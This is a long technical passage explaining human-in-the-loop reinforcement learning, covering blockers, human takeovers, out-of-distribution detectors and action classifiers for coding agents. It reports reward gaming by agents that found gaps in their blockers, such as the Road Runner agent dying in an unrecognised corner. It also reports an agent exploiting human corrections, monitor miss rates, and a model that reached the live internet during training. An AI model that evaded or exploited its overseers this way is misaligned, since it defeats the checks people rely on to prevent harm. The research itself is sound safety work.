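However, an agent trained with corrections can eventually learn to manage without them. In one version of the training in *Guided by Guardrails*, the agent first learned to reach the goal and then to avoid the obstacle, and by the end the filter hardly ever intervened. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) removed the filter after training, and their humanoid robot still avoided obstacles and climbed stairs safely. The rule in HIRL that the blocker must never stop applies to agents that are still learning. A policy that no longer changes cannot forget what it has learned. The frozen Pong agent with no randomness, for example, made no attempts. A fixed policy can still go wrong in situations that its training did not cover.

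### One Pong blocker, many agents

The Pong blocker learned from a human's oversight of a single agent, but Saunders and colleagues found that it worked equally well with others. They tried it on agents of the same type with different network designs and settings, on an agent that used a form of Q-learning, and on an agent they had trained to seek out the catastrophe by rewarding it for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophic action without preventing the agents from mastering the game.

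A reusable blocker saves a lot of work, because researchers can try out a new agent without watching it from the beginning. The blocker transferred between agents in Pong, despite the distribution shift caused by each agent visiting different states, because the catastrophe is very simple. Whether the paddle is about to enter the zone depends only on its position and the chosen action, not on the ball or the score. Every route into the zone passes through the same few positions near the bottom of the screen, and the human had labelled about 120 examples of them. A tiny network, with two layers of four image filters each, was enough to recognise them.

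The agent that sought out the catastrophe was a demanding but incomplete test of the blocker. It had learned to enter the zone in an altered version of the game with no blocker, where the obvious route worked, so it had no reason to look for unusual routes that a blocker might miss. The Road Runner agent did have a reason to look for them, because throughout its training with the blocker it could earn extra points by dying.

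### How the Road Runner agent learned to die unnoticed

Agents are known to discover a flaw in Road Runner's scoring. If the bird dies at exactly the right moment, it has to repeat part of the first level. The second level takes a long time to master, and until then the agent earns more points by repeating the first. It therefore learns to die on purpose, a pattern no human player would stay stuck in.

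The blocker should have prevented this, since every death on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Early in training it did, and deaths were rare except in a few short bursts when the blocker failed. The agent's score fell as deaths rose in those bursts, so it gained nothing from the failures.

After 16 million frames, the death rate rose again and almost reached the level of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues watched videos of the agent and saw that the blocker was still stopping the usual trick, but the agent had found another one. It ran along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. They presume that the blocker failed because this position looks different from other positions in the game.

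They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This second blocker produced the Road Runner result in the table of the three games.

Correcting existing labels adds no new situations to the training data, so the improvement suggests that the mistakes had made the blocker worse on far more than the mislabelled frames. Cleaning labels takes little effort and is clearly worth doing before a handover, but here the researchers knew something was wrong only because the agent had already died thousands of times. The second exploit appeared after 800 times as many frames as the human had labelled, and an agent in a preliminary experiment had found different gaps in an even earlier blocker. The Road Runner blocker was also a very small network by today's standards.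 A modern image classifier would probably miss fewer deaths, but the agent would still gain reward from each one the classifier missed.

### How rewards widen small gaps

Distribution shift explains why the blocker encountered unfamiliar screens, but not why the agent kept returning to the one corner where the blocker failed.

The agent went back because of the reward. A penalty makes it less likely to repeat a way of dying that the blocker recognises, but the points it gains make it more likely to repeat one that the blocker misses. Ordinary learning is therefore enough to steer the agent towards the blocker's mistakes, even without any information that a blocker exists. Saunders and colleagues describe this process as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

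Suppose a game has ten ways to die, the agent at first tries them equally often, and the blocker recognises nine. The blocker's recall on held-out examples from this period is 90 per cent. After enough training, the agent uses only the tenth way, because the other nine bring penalties, and the unchanged blocker stops none of its attempts. If the blocker recognised 999 ways out of a thousand, the agent would take longer to find the remaining one, but the result could be the same as long as the agent kept exploring and dying brought more reward than playing.

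A blocker's recall before the handover therefore poorly predicts its later performance when the agent can gain reward from a catastrophe. Prakash and colleagues' agents could not gain reward by stepping into the water, so they had no incentive to find more gaps in the blocker.

Designers can reduce this incentive by correcting the reward. In Road Runner, they could give no points for road the bird has already covered. This works only for flaws they know about, and better agents tend to find more flaws. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the company's more capable models were better at exploiting flaws in their tasks and reward functions.

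### Bringing the human back

If a person had resumed watching the Road Runner agent at 16 million frames, they could have blocked the new trick the first time and given the blocker the labels it lacked. It is hard to know when to resume. A program that detects unfamiliar states could decide this, but Saunders and colleagues hold it to a strict standard. For every new kind of catastrophe, it must either block the action itself or make sure a human is watching. In some environments the human need not be on call, because the program can block any action that might lead to an unfamiliar state, and a person can check later whether the action was safe.

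Current detectors fall well short of this standard. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight of them on a simulated lunar lander. A fully trained agent flew normally for 166 steps before the researchers introduced one of nine faults, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine. Each detector's score was how often it rated a faulty step higher than a normal step at the same point in the flight, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was above 0.99 for noisy or missing sensor readings, but only 0.70 for delayed readings and 0.64 for a fault that affected only the main engine.

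Many alarms were also late or false. The detector with the best average score, 0.87, took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. The fastest took 49. In a game like Pong, where the last safe moment comes just before the catastrophe, even a short delay can make an alarm useless. When Mittag and colleagues set the detectors to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps, the best one raised false alarms on 38 per cent of normal steps.

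Mild changes were harder to detect than severe ones. When the researchers reduced one fault from 0.8 to 0.1 on their severity scale, the same detector's score fell from 0.93 to 0.61. This is discouraging for HIRL, because an agent's behaviour may change gradually as it learns. However, the agent in this benchmark did not change, and every fault came from outside it, so the results do not show how well a detector would detect changes in an agent's own behaviour. The bird in the corner might have been an easy case because it looked so unusual.

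More elaborate detectors do not necessarily work better. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a detector that compares how likely each change in the environment is forwards and backwards in time, and found it no better than one that uses only the forward direction. It concludes that alarms can help a system halt or switch to a backup controller but cannot guarantee safety.

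The range of training data matters as well. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), a helper model learned when an agent should ask for help. When the helper was trained only on states from the best policy's runs, it asked for a lot of help on new tasks and the agent still often failed. When it was trained on all the states the researchers had collected, the agent succeeded more often and the amount of help used was closer to what they had expected. The Space Invaders overseers had a similar problem when their agent stayed on the left of the screen.

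Once the human has returned, the blocker has to learn from the new labels. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, measured how much this kind of updating can help. They replayed 434 recorded runs of robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and a monitor scored how likely each run was to fail. Without further training, a monitor had a 62 per cent chance of scoring a failed run above a successful one on the task it had learned from. This fell to 54 per cent, close to guessing, after an unannounced change of task or robot policy.

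A second monitor adjusted the last layer of its network after every run, using only whether the run had succeeded or failed. It averaged 66 per cent after a change. Both monitors were at 53 per cent in the first ten runs, but in runs 21 to 30 the second was at 71 per cent and the first at 51. The updates did some harm when nothing had changed, with the second monitor at 56 per cent and the first at 62.

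Ten runs without improvement would be a long time to wait when failures are catastrophic, and this monitor learns to recognize failure only from runs that fail. A human overseer can provide the same information more safely, because blocking an action produces a label without an accident. It therefore makes sense to bring the human back before a known change, such as a new task or a major update to the agent, and to use automatic detectors for unplanned changes.

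*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks, while a robot arm is moving, whether a learned safety boundary still holds. Without intervention, the arm left its safe region in 83 of 180 runs with faults. With the monitor on, an alarm stops the arm and locks its brakes, which gives the researchers time to retrain the system on the data from these runs. In a simpler test system that never left its safe region, the boundary itself caused all the alarms, and retraining eliminated them. Retraining can therefore also reduce false alarms, which is important if people are to keep responding to alarms.

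The returning overseer can also be a program. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert driving policy takes control when the predicted danger passes an adjustable threshold. The expert keeps control for a short time to prevent rapid switching, and the agent learns from the expert's actions. This saves human time but requires an expert that is already reliable where the agent is not.

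### Action classifiers for language-model agents

Developers now use similar classifiers while people are using language-model agents that write code and run commands on a user's computer, to block actions before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that its classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It wrongly stopped 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. A stricter first stage, used alone, would have missed 6.6 per cent of the unauthorised actions but stopped 8.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Setting the threshold of a HIRL blocker involves the same trade-off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12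 to 7 per cent after the company improved the classifier. In another test, the classifier stopped 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid human testers stopped 13.6 per cent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer at OpenAI that judges only actions reaching outside a restricted area of the computer. It missed 9.7 per cent of artificial cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions and 0.7 per cent of those in which hostile text had misled the agent, and it approved 99.1 per cent of real requests. Each company designed its own tests, so these figures do not show which classifier is better. Both systems also intervene after repeated refusals, so an agent has far fewer chances to find a gap than the Road Runner agent had.

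During training, OpenAI's monitors flag actions instead of blocking them. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a reviewing model checks the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs at the end of each turn, after the agent has acted. The system alerts a person if it finds a serious problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 the system took up to 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet during training, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the company's training guidelines from the same month, which propose pausing a run automatically after such an alert, though such a pause could only prevent further harm,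 not undo the action that triggered it.

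## Learning from a human who takes over the controls

An agent can learn that an action was wrong from either a block or a takeover, but a takeover can also show it what to do instead. Suppose the cup-carrying robot drifts towards the stairs, and the overseer picks up a joystick, steers it back to the middle of the landing and lets go. The training program now has a record of when the human stepped in, the action the robot was proposing, and every corrective movement that followed. These data all come from the edge of the landing, where a competent person carrying the cup would never go.

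The human may also step in late or steer badly, and the agent may learn to rely on the human to intervene.

### Copying the corrections

The simplest way to use a takeover is to train the agent to imitate it. In an older method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a partly trained policy and an expert each chose an action at every step, and the car carried out one of the two at random, with weighted odds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this works badly with human experts. A driver whose steering only sometimes takes effect feels something like a lag in the controls and may start to overcorrect, and the program then records the overcorrections as expert actions. In their human-gated version, the person takes over when they consider the situation unsafe and keeps uninterrupted control until the car is safe again. The policy learns to copy these recoveries,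 along with an initial set of ordinary demonstrations.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. The policies trained on 10,000 demonstrated actions, then on five more rounds of about 2,000 expert actions each. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road in the first 5,000 samples. The DAgger policy crashed once and left the road once, and a policy that learned from demonstrations alone crashed once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to be statistically convincing.

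They also used the takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's uncertainty. The policy was a group of neural networks, and its uncertainty was measured by how much the networks disagreed. The program recorded this disagreement at each takeover and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of the recorded values. In simulation, the policy crashed 12 times as often when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started in situations below it.

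A policy that only imitates human corrections has no way of finding anything better than those corrections. It also learns nothing from its own driving between takeovers.

### How HACO learns without a reward

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, use both the human's driving and the agent's. Their method, HACO, is reinforcement learning without a reward function, so the agent gets no points for progress and no penalty for a crash. It learns about good driving only from when the human takes over and what the human then does.

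During training, the car follows a mixture of two policies:

π_b(a | s) = π_n(a | s) (1 − I(s, a)) + π_h(a | s) G(s)

Here π_n is the agent's policy and π_h is the human's. I(s, a) is 1 if the human would reject action a in state s and 0 otherwise, and G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes an action the human would reject in state s. Suppose the agent would drive straight with probability 0.7 and swerve towards a traffic cone with probability 0.3, and the human rejects the swerve. The agent drives 70 per cent of the time in that state and the human drives the other 30 per cent. All the training data come from this mixture, which is safer than the agent alone.

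In place of a reward, the agent learns a value function from the human's choices. At each step of a takeover, the program has two actions for the same state, the agent's proposal a_n and the human's action a_h. Training reduces the difference

Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)

so that the human's action ends up with the higher value. A second part of the training carries these values back to earlier states, as in Q-learning but with the reward left out. If a lane change leads to a stretch of road where the agent can do what the human prefers, the lane change gains value too, although nobody ever scored it. The agent also receives a bonus for varying its actions, which encourages it to explore whatever the human permits.

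Finally, the agent pays a cost for triggering a takeover. The cost is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the human's, so it runs from 0 when they point the same way to 2 when they are opposites. For example, write each action as a pair, with steering first (right is positive) and the pedals second (accelerating is positive). The agent proposes (0.6, 0.8), a right turn with plenty of throttle. The human takes over, steers left and brakes, (−0.8, −0.6). Both pairs have length 1, so the cosine is

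0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.96

and the cost is 1.96. If the human had chosen (0.8, 0.6) instead, the cosine would have been 0.96 and the cost only 0.04. The formula compares directions and ignores strength, which is a weakness. An agent that touches the brake, (0, −0.1), when the human makes an emergency stop, (0, −1), pays nothing.

The program applies this cost only at the first step of a takeover, because the agent's action at that step made the human intervene. A separate value function, Q^int, estimates the total future cost of takeovers, so the agent can also learn to avoid situations that usually lead to a takeover. The policy maximises Q plus the bonus for variety, minus Q^int.

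### Fifty minutes of supervised driving

Li and colleagues trained the agent in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads, and placed traffic, cones and warning triangles along them. One person sat at a steering wheel with pedals and pressed a paddle to take over. The agent trained on 50 road scenes and then drove alone in 50 others. Training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes. The human drove for 8,316 of those steps (28 per cent), with the share falling as training went on.

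| Method | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Success on unseen roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% |
| Imitation with extra weight on takeovers | 50,000 | 77 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% |
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 36,000 | None (no driving) | 1% |

The second row shows the closest competitor that learned from a reward, an agent trained with the standard algorithm soft actor-critic. It had 92 times as many violations as HACO, mainly because it trained for 33 times as long. HACO had about 1.0 violations per thousand steps and the competitor about 2.8. Some of the competitor's steps also came late in training, when it already drove well. Most of HACO's safety gain therefore came from learning quickly, and a smaller part from the human's protection at each step.

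A violation here is a collision with a vehicle or an obstacle. Thirty violations in 50 minutes is one collision every 100 seconds, even with an attentive person at the wheel. If a collision counts as a catastrophe, HACO greatly reduced the number of catastrophes but was far from eliminating them. The finished policy was also no safer than its competitor, averaging 0.79 collisions per trip on the unseen roads against the competitor's 0.73. The human expert averaged 0.16.

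Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of failures during training. The limit rises with the rate at which the human's own actions are unsafe and the rate at which the human fails to stop an unsafe action. Each rate is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so at their value of 0.99 the multiplier is 100. The limit also grows with the range of actions the human tolerates. The guarantee therefore depends on how reliable the overseer is, and it does not cover the agent driving alone.

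The agent also learned quickly in CARLA, a second simulator, where it saw the road as a top-down image. After 8,000 steps, or about 10 minutes, it completed 35 per cent of its trips in an unfamiliar town, which is still far too few to be useful. A reward-trained agent needed 500,000 steps to match that rate and had about seven times as many violations in the test.

The agent also picked up the human's habits. People usually rescued the car by slowing down, so the agent learned to drive slowly and give way often at junctions. When the human stepped in less often and drove for longer each time, the agent's success rate on unseen roads fell to 40 per cent.

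### Agents that exploit the human or avoid them

Li and colleagues ran two further experiments, each only once, to test whether the takeover cost was necessary. The agents in both experiments had a success rate of zero, but for opposite reasons.

The first agent was not penalized for takeovers, and it learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. During training, the human always steered it back, and HACO gives the human's actions high values by design, so heading for the edge reliably led to high-value driving. The value function described the agent and human together and did not separate out the human's contribution. When the agent was tested with nobody to take over, the car left the road. This agent had learned to exploit the human's correct interventions, whereas the agent in Road Runner had exploited a gap in its blocker.

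The second agent received a constant cost of 1 for every takeover, whatever it had been doing, and it learned not to move from its starting point. Li and colleagues trace this to human reaction time. Suppose the car drifts towards a cone for half a second, then starts to steer away just as the human takes the wheel. The constant cost is applied to steering away, which was correct. After this happens enough times, the agent cannot distinguish good driving from bad, and it learns to stay parked because a parked car never triggers a takeover. The cosine cost largely avoids the problem, because it is almost zero when the agent is already steering the same way as the human.

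In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed the general case, in which the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose. They found that some common algorithms ignore the changes completely, while others try to varying degrees to avoid changes that lower their reward. Developers can therefore discourage an agent from getting around its overseer by choosing the right algorithm. HACO is designed to teach the agent to avoid takeovers, which is safe as long as the agent can do so only by driving well or standing still. If it could also prevent takeovers by jamming the paddle, it would have the same incentive to do that.

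Avoiding takeovers is a poor goal by itself. A method called RLIF gives the agent a negative reward at the start of each takeover and does not assume that the human's corrections are good. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one RLIF agent on takeover signals alone and another that also received a reward for finishing the task. The two did about equally well for the first 3,000 steps. After that, the agent trained on takeover signals alone deteriorated rapidly, because it was learning mainly to avoid takeovers and had nothing to guide it towards the goal.

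### From driving to robot arms

On physical robots, a task reward is often easy to provide, because a camera can show, for example, whether a plug is in its socket. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines such a reward with human takeovers in a system called HIL-SERL. Later methods often build on HIL-SERL or are compared with it. One such method, *ReF-HIL* (2026), shapes the agent's value function around the human's actions.

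In HIL-SERL, operators first collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure to train a classifier that gives the robot a reward of 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise. They then record 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, an operator watches the robot and can move it with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls motion in three dimensions.

HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience. One holds the demonstrations and the human's takeovers, and the other holds everything that happens during training, including the takeovers. Each learning step draws equally from the two, so at least half of the data always comes from a human, however long the agent has practised alone. The human's actions don't have to be the best ones, because the reward determines how good they are. The human only needs to be able to get the robot out of trouble and show it some ways to succeed.

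Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot, because this makes the robot overestimate the value of its situation, especially early in training. This is probably because it credits the steps before the takeover with a success it could not have reached alone. They found that short, specific corrections worked better, with the robot exploring by itself in between.

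The robots assembled computer motherboards, furniture and a car dashboard, among other tasks. On each of 12 tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. Policies trained by imitation had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. Most of these policies were trained by HG-DAgger with a comparable number of takeovers.

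When the researchers replaced the takeovers with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48 per cent at inserting a memory card and to zero at assembling the dashboard. It stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan. That movement is too fast for takeovers to be practical, so the robot already had to learn it from demonstrations and practice.

### Rescuing a robot and helping one that is stuck

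HIL-SERL's operators take over when the robot is heading for a state it can't recover from, or when it is stuck in an unhelpful habit that would take a long time to unlearn. Taking over can prevent harm in the first case, but only saves time in the second. For example, if the operator looks away while the robot is nudging a plug against the wrong side of a socket, the robot only wastes an attempt.

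The program records both kinds of intervention in the same way, and both count towards the intervention rate. A falling rate therefore shows that the robot needs less help, but not that it has become less dangerous. In HIL-SERL, much of the protection comes from a low-level controller that limits the robot's movements so that it can explore even with random actions. Its results are strong evidence that takeovers speed up learning, but they provide much less evidence about whether takeovers prevent accidents. The HACO experiments provide more evidence about accident prevention because a late takeover often meant a crash.

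Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied when people step in. Eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers had already trained strong policies for the same tasks, which let them estimate how good any action was. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but its recent progress had stalled or gone backwards.

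The study's instructions partly explain this result, since participants were told to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. The simulation also posed no danger to anyone, whereas people watching a robot near a staircase would probably react to a single bad movement. But most experiments with robot arms are more like the study, so a takeover may not point to any one mistake. Penalizing the last action before the takeover can then be quite arbitrary.

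Stalled progress is also far from a complete explanation of when people take over. In data the researchers had set aside, a simple rule based on it flagged 61 per cent of the moments when the human was in control, but only 17.5 per cent of the moments it flagged were ones when the human was in control. A rule based on bad actions did worse, at 45 and 11 per cent. Researchers want such rules to test algorithms without tiring out volunteers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by training an agent to decide when to step in, how to correct the robot and when to hand back control.

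### Takeovers at inconsistent times

The same person will choose different moments to step in when watching the same recording of a robot failing more than once. Zhang and colleagues showed two operators 100 such videos, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

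A late takeover hardly matters for a robot stuck at a socket, but the robot on the polished landing covers half a metre in a third of a second and five metres in 3.3 seconds, and it needs 2.25 metres to stop. No learning algorithm can make up for a takeover that comes too late, though a forecast on a screen might prompt the human to act sooner.

GAINS, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, assumes that the human recognises failure but reacts at varying times. The agent receives +10 for success and −1 for the step just before a takeover. Because the timing varies, the same action in the same state brings the penalty only some of the time. An ordinary value function would average these results into one number, whereas GAINS estimates the whole range of possible returns. It discards the few highest estimates to guard against overoptimism and chooses actions by their worse outcomes.

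Suppose a robot can push a box quickly or carefully. The quick push returns 9 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4. The careful push always returns 3. An agent that compares averages chooses the quick push, but one that compares only the worse half of each push's outcomes chooses the careful push, because 3 is better than −1.

In the simulated tests, people decided when to take over, but pretrained policies made the corrective movements, so differences in operators' skill could not affect the results. On a task that involved pushing three boxes into place, GAINS reached 94 per cent success, and its final policy had no safety violations. Violations included leaving the workspace, moving too fast and the robot hitting itself. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4 per cent and training produced an average of 28 more violations in total. On two real tasks,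 picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed 90 per cent success within an hour. In these tasks, human operators made the corrections themselves as well as deciding when to take over.

Another of their tests shows why violation counts can mislead. When the researchers replaced GAINS's training loss with a standard one that responds less strongly to rare successes, the agent committed fewer violations, but its success fell by 30.7 per cent. It had become too cautious to finish the task, a milder form of the problem with the HACO agent that never left its starting point.

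### Corrections that are only roughly right

Human corrections are often poor. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people's actions during takeovers implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best available action, compared with 1.91 times when people controlled the robot in the same way during ordinary demonstrations. About 30 per cent of takeovers moved the robot further from its goal. Depending on the participant and task, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. HACO always ranks the human's action higher, so it would have learned the wrong ranking from many of the rest.

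Precise corrections are even harder with more complicated robots. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad examples. It cites evidence from robot hands that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make the hand jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. Such a jump could cause harm even when the person took over to prevent it.

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes less about the human. It treats a takeover as a sign that the human prefers their action to the one it replaced, even if their action is not the best one. The agent still learns from a task reward, but a second training signal pulls its actions towards the human's choice and away from the rejected one. A learned number between 0 and 1, called the gate, sets how strong this pull is in each state.

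The gate depends on how much better the human's action looks than what the agent would do now. Its target is σ(A), where A is the estimated value of the human's action minus that of the agent's current choice, and σ(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−A)). The target is 0.73 if the human's action is worth 1 more, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.27 if the agent's is worth 1 more. The human's action therefore has less influence as the agent's own choices improve relative to it. In states where no human has taken over, training pushes the gate towards zero so that the agent does not apply the human's advice where it may not hold.

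Mo and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, with no human help during the final trials.

| Method | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |

They attribute HACO's failure to the missing task reward. This is plausible, since a version of OHP-RL without reinforcement learning had a success rate of only 34 per cent on the bell task. It also suggests that HACO's success at driving may not carry over to tasks where the human's corrections are clumsier and success is rare.

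SiLRI, the closest competing method, models how the human behaves in each state and adjusts how closely the agent should imitate them. *BEE* (2026) points out that SiLRI sets a single limit for each state, so it cannot account for the fact that a person may guide the robot's height precisely but its sideways position carelessly.

The most relevant test for safety used deliberately coarse corrections. The operator only moved the robot away from danger, as a person in a hurry would, and no longer steered it towards a good path for the sandbag. The success rate fell from 66 to 30 per cent for SiLRI and from 68 to 52 per cent for OHP-RL. An emergency takeover usually shows the agent how to escape but seldom how to finish the job, so a method that copies it closely learns to retreat.

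The gate helped in the bell task, where the robot has to press the bell from above because a sideways approach tips the bell over. An agent without the preference signal tended to hurry and slide sideways near the bell. In OHP-RL, the gate was strongest in the small region where that mistake was likely. When the researchers fixed the gate at 0.5 everywhere, success dropped from 100 to 76 per cent.

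### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

Q-OIL, a method that Teegavarapu and colleagues based on their study, also assumes that human corrections are imperfect but usually steer the agent in a useful direction. It gives the agent a small bonus for each action in a takeover, to make it explore where the human led it. GAINS, by contrast, penalises the step before the takeover.

With an ordinary value function, a bonus for takeovers would encourage the robot to exploit the human. Suppose each step of a takeover earns 0.5, finishing the task earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. A ten-step takeover is then worth about 4.8 when it begins, far more than finishing the task. Q-learning passes that value back to the earlier steps, where the robot was getting stuck, so the robot learns to get stuck again. The HACO agent without a takeover cost drove at the edge of the road for much the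 same reason.

Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions. The first learns only from the task reward. The second, which guides the agent's choices, adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of the future from the first:

Q_opt(s, a) ← task reward + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

An action during the takeover gets a bonus of 0.5, and the action that led to the takeover gets none. The bonus also fades on its own as the agent improves, because takeovers make up a smaller share of the agent's experience. A mild imitation term helps early in training.

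The researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. As the bonus grew, the success rate hardly changed with two value functions but fell with one. In a small grid world, the agent with a single value function overvalued every square it had visited and got stuck before reaching the goal.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the methods it was compared with, and required almost 30 per cent less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues then used it to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two arms. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, while the best competing method never succeeded. The human was in control for 18 per cent of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25 per cent with the competing method. When the robot had to pour coffee beans from a test tube, it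 succeeded in seven of ten trials with Q-OIL and three of ten with the competing method, and the human was in control for 11 and 24 per cent of the training steps respectively.

These tests were small, and one person supervised all the training on the single arm. The robots also needed help more than restraint. The bonus encourages the agent to return to the places where the human took over and practise there, which is sensible when the robot is working at the pocket of a backpack. At the top of a staircase, the bonus would bring the robot back to the edge, and the overseer would have to be ready to intervene every time.

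## Checking predicted actions before they are carried out

Blocking the last action before a crash is too late when the catastrophe is not locally avoidable, as with the robot rolling along the polished landing. To block in time, a person or a program must predict where the agent's current course will lead.

### How far ahead to look

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a simple test of this problem called PuckWorld. The agent moves a puck across a flat surface to a target and must keep it out of a barrier in the middle. The puck's top speed is 0.025 units of distance per step. In one version, the agent can change its speed by up to 0.025 per step, so it can stop the puck almost at once. In the other, the limit is 0.002, and a puck at top speed needs 0.025/0.002 = 12.5 steps to stop. While braking, it travels

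v² / 2a = 0.025² / (2 × 0.002) ≈ 0.156

At full speed, the puck covers that distance in 6.25 steps, so if it is heading straight for the barrier, the agent must start braking about seven steps before the collision. A blocker that checks only the next step doesn't detect the danger until the puck is about to enter the barrier, and by then every available action takes it inside.

The same calculation gives the shortest useful forecast. A prediction that runs n steps ahead at full speed reaches 0.025n units, so it needs at least seven steps to cover the braking distance. In general, the forecast must cover v/2a steps, half the time that braking takes. (Steering around the barrier may need less room.)

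A human could block the slow puck early, but they would have to judge its braking distance at every speed, and the blocker would have to learn that judgement from their labels. Xu and colleagues make the human's job easier by leaving the prediction to a model.

### Imagining the trajectory

The method is called MBHI, short for model-based reinforcement learning with human intervention. A human labels states by whether the puck is in the barrier at that moment. They do not have to review plans or predicted paths, or work out which earlier states already made entering the barrier unavoidable. The program uses these labels to train four blockers, which start from different random weights and see the examples in different orders. The agent also learns four models of the environment, each predicting the next state from the current state and action.

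Before the agent acts, each model predicts a trajectory several steps long, with the agent's current policy choosing the imagined actions. All four blockers score every predicted step. The program averages the scores for each step and takes the highest average:

p = max over steps c of the average of B(i, j, c)

Here B(i, j, c) is the danger score that blocker i gives to step c of the trajectory from model j. If the averages are 0.02 for the first six steps and 0.97 for the seventh, p is 0.97. The threshold in PuckWorld is 0.96, so the program replaces the action, even though the next step would be harmless.

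The substitute comes from a planner that uses model predictive control. It samples 128 sequences of ten actions, predicts the outcome of each and adjusts them to improve their scores. A sequence scores well if it earns reward, has a low predicted danger and avoids states like those the human labelled unsafe. The planner then samples again around the best sequences. After five rounds, the agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and the check repeats from the new state.

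Xu and colleagues tested the planner by sending an agent towards the forbidden area at full speed from ten positions around it. The planner prevented more catastrophes than simpler planners that only sampled actions at random or did not use the models to improve the samples.

The agent's penalty depends on its present state because a forecast of danger applies to a whole course of action, not just the next move. In PuckWorld, the penalty equals the average danger score when that score is below 0.92, and 100 times the score when it is above 0.92. Raising the score from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore raises the penalty from 0.9 to 95. Lowering the 0.92 threshold too far made the agent learn more slowly without preventing more catastrophes.

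The agent also receives a bonus for visiting places where its models disagree, because experience there improves the forecasts. The bonus shrinks as the danger score rises, so the agent has little incentive to explore the barrier.

### Five tasks and a comparison with HIRL

Xu and colleagues tested MBHI on five simulated tasks, after a few hours of human labelling for each type of environment. They set the forecast length separately for each task.

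| Task | Catastrophe | Steps predicted |
|---|---|---|
| PuckWorld, weak acceleration | Puck enters the barrier | 10 |
| PuckWorld, strong acceleration | Puck enters the barrier | 1 |
| Reacher | Two-jointed arm hits a vertical bar | 8 |
| Ant-Limit | Four-legged robot crosses a boundary on either side | 10 |
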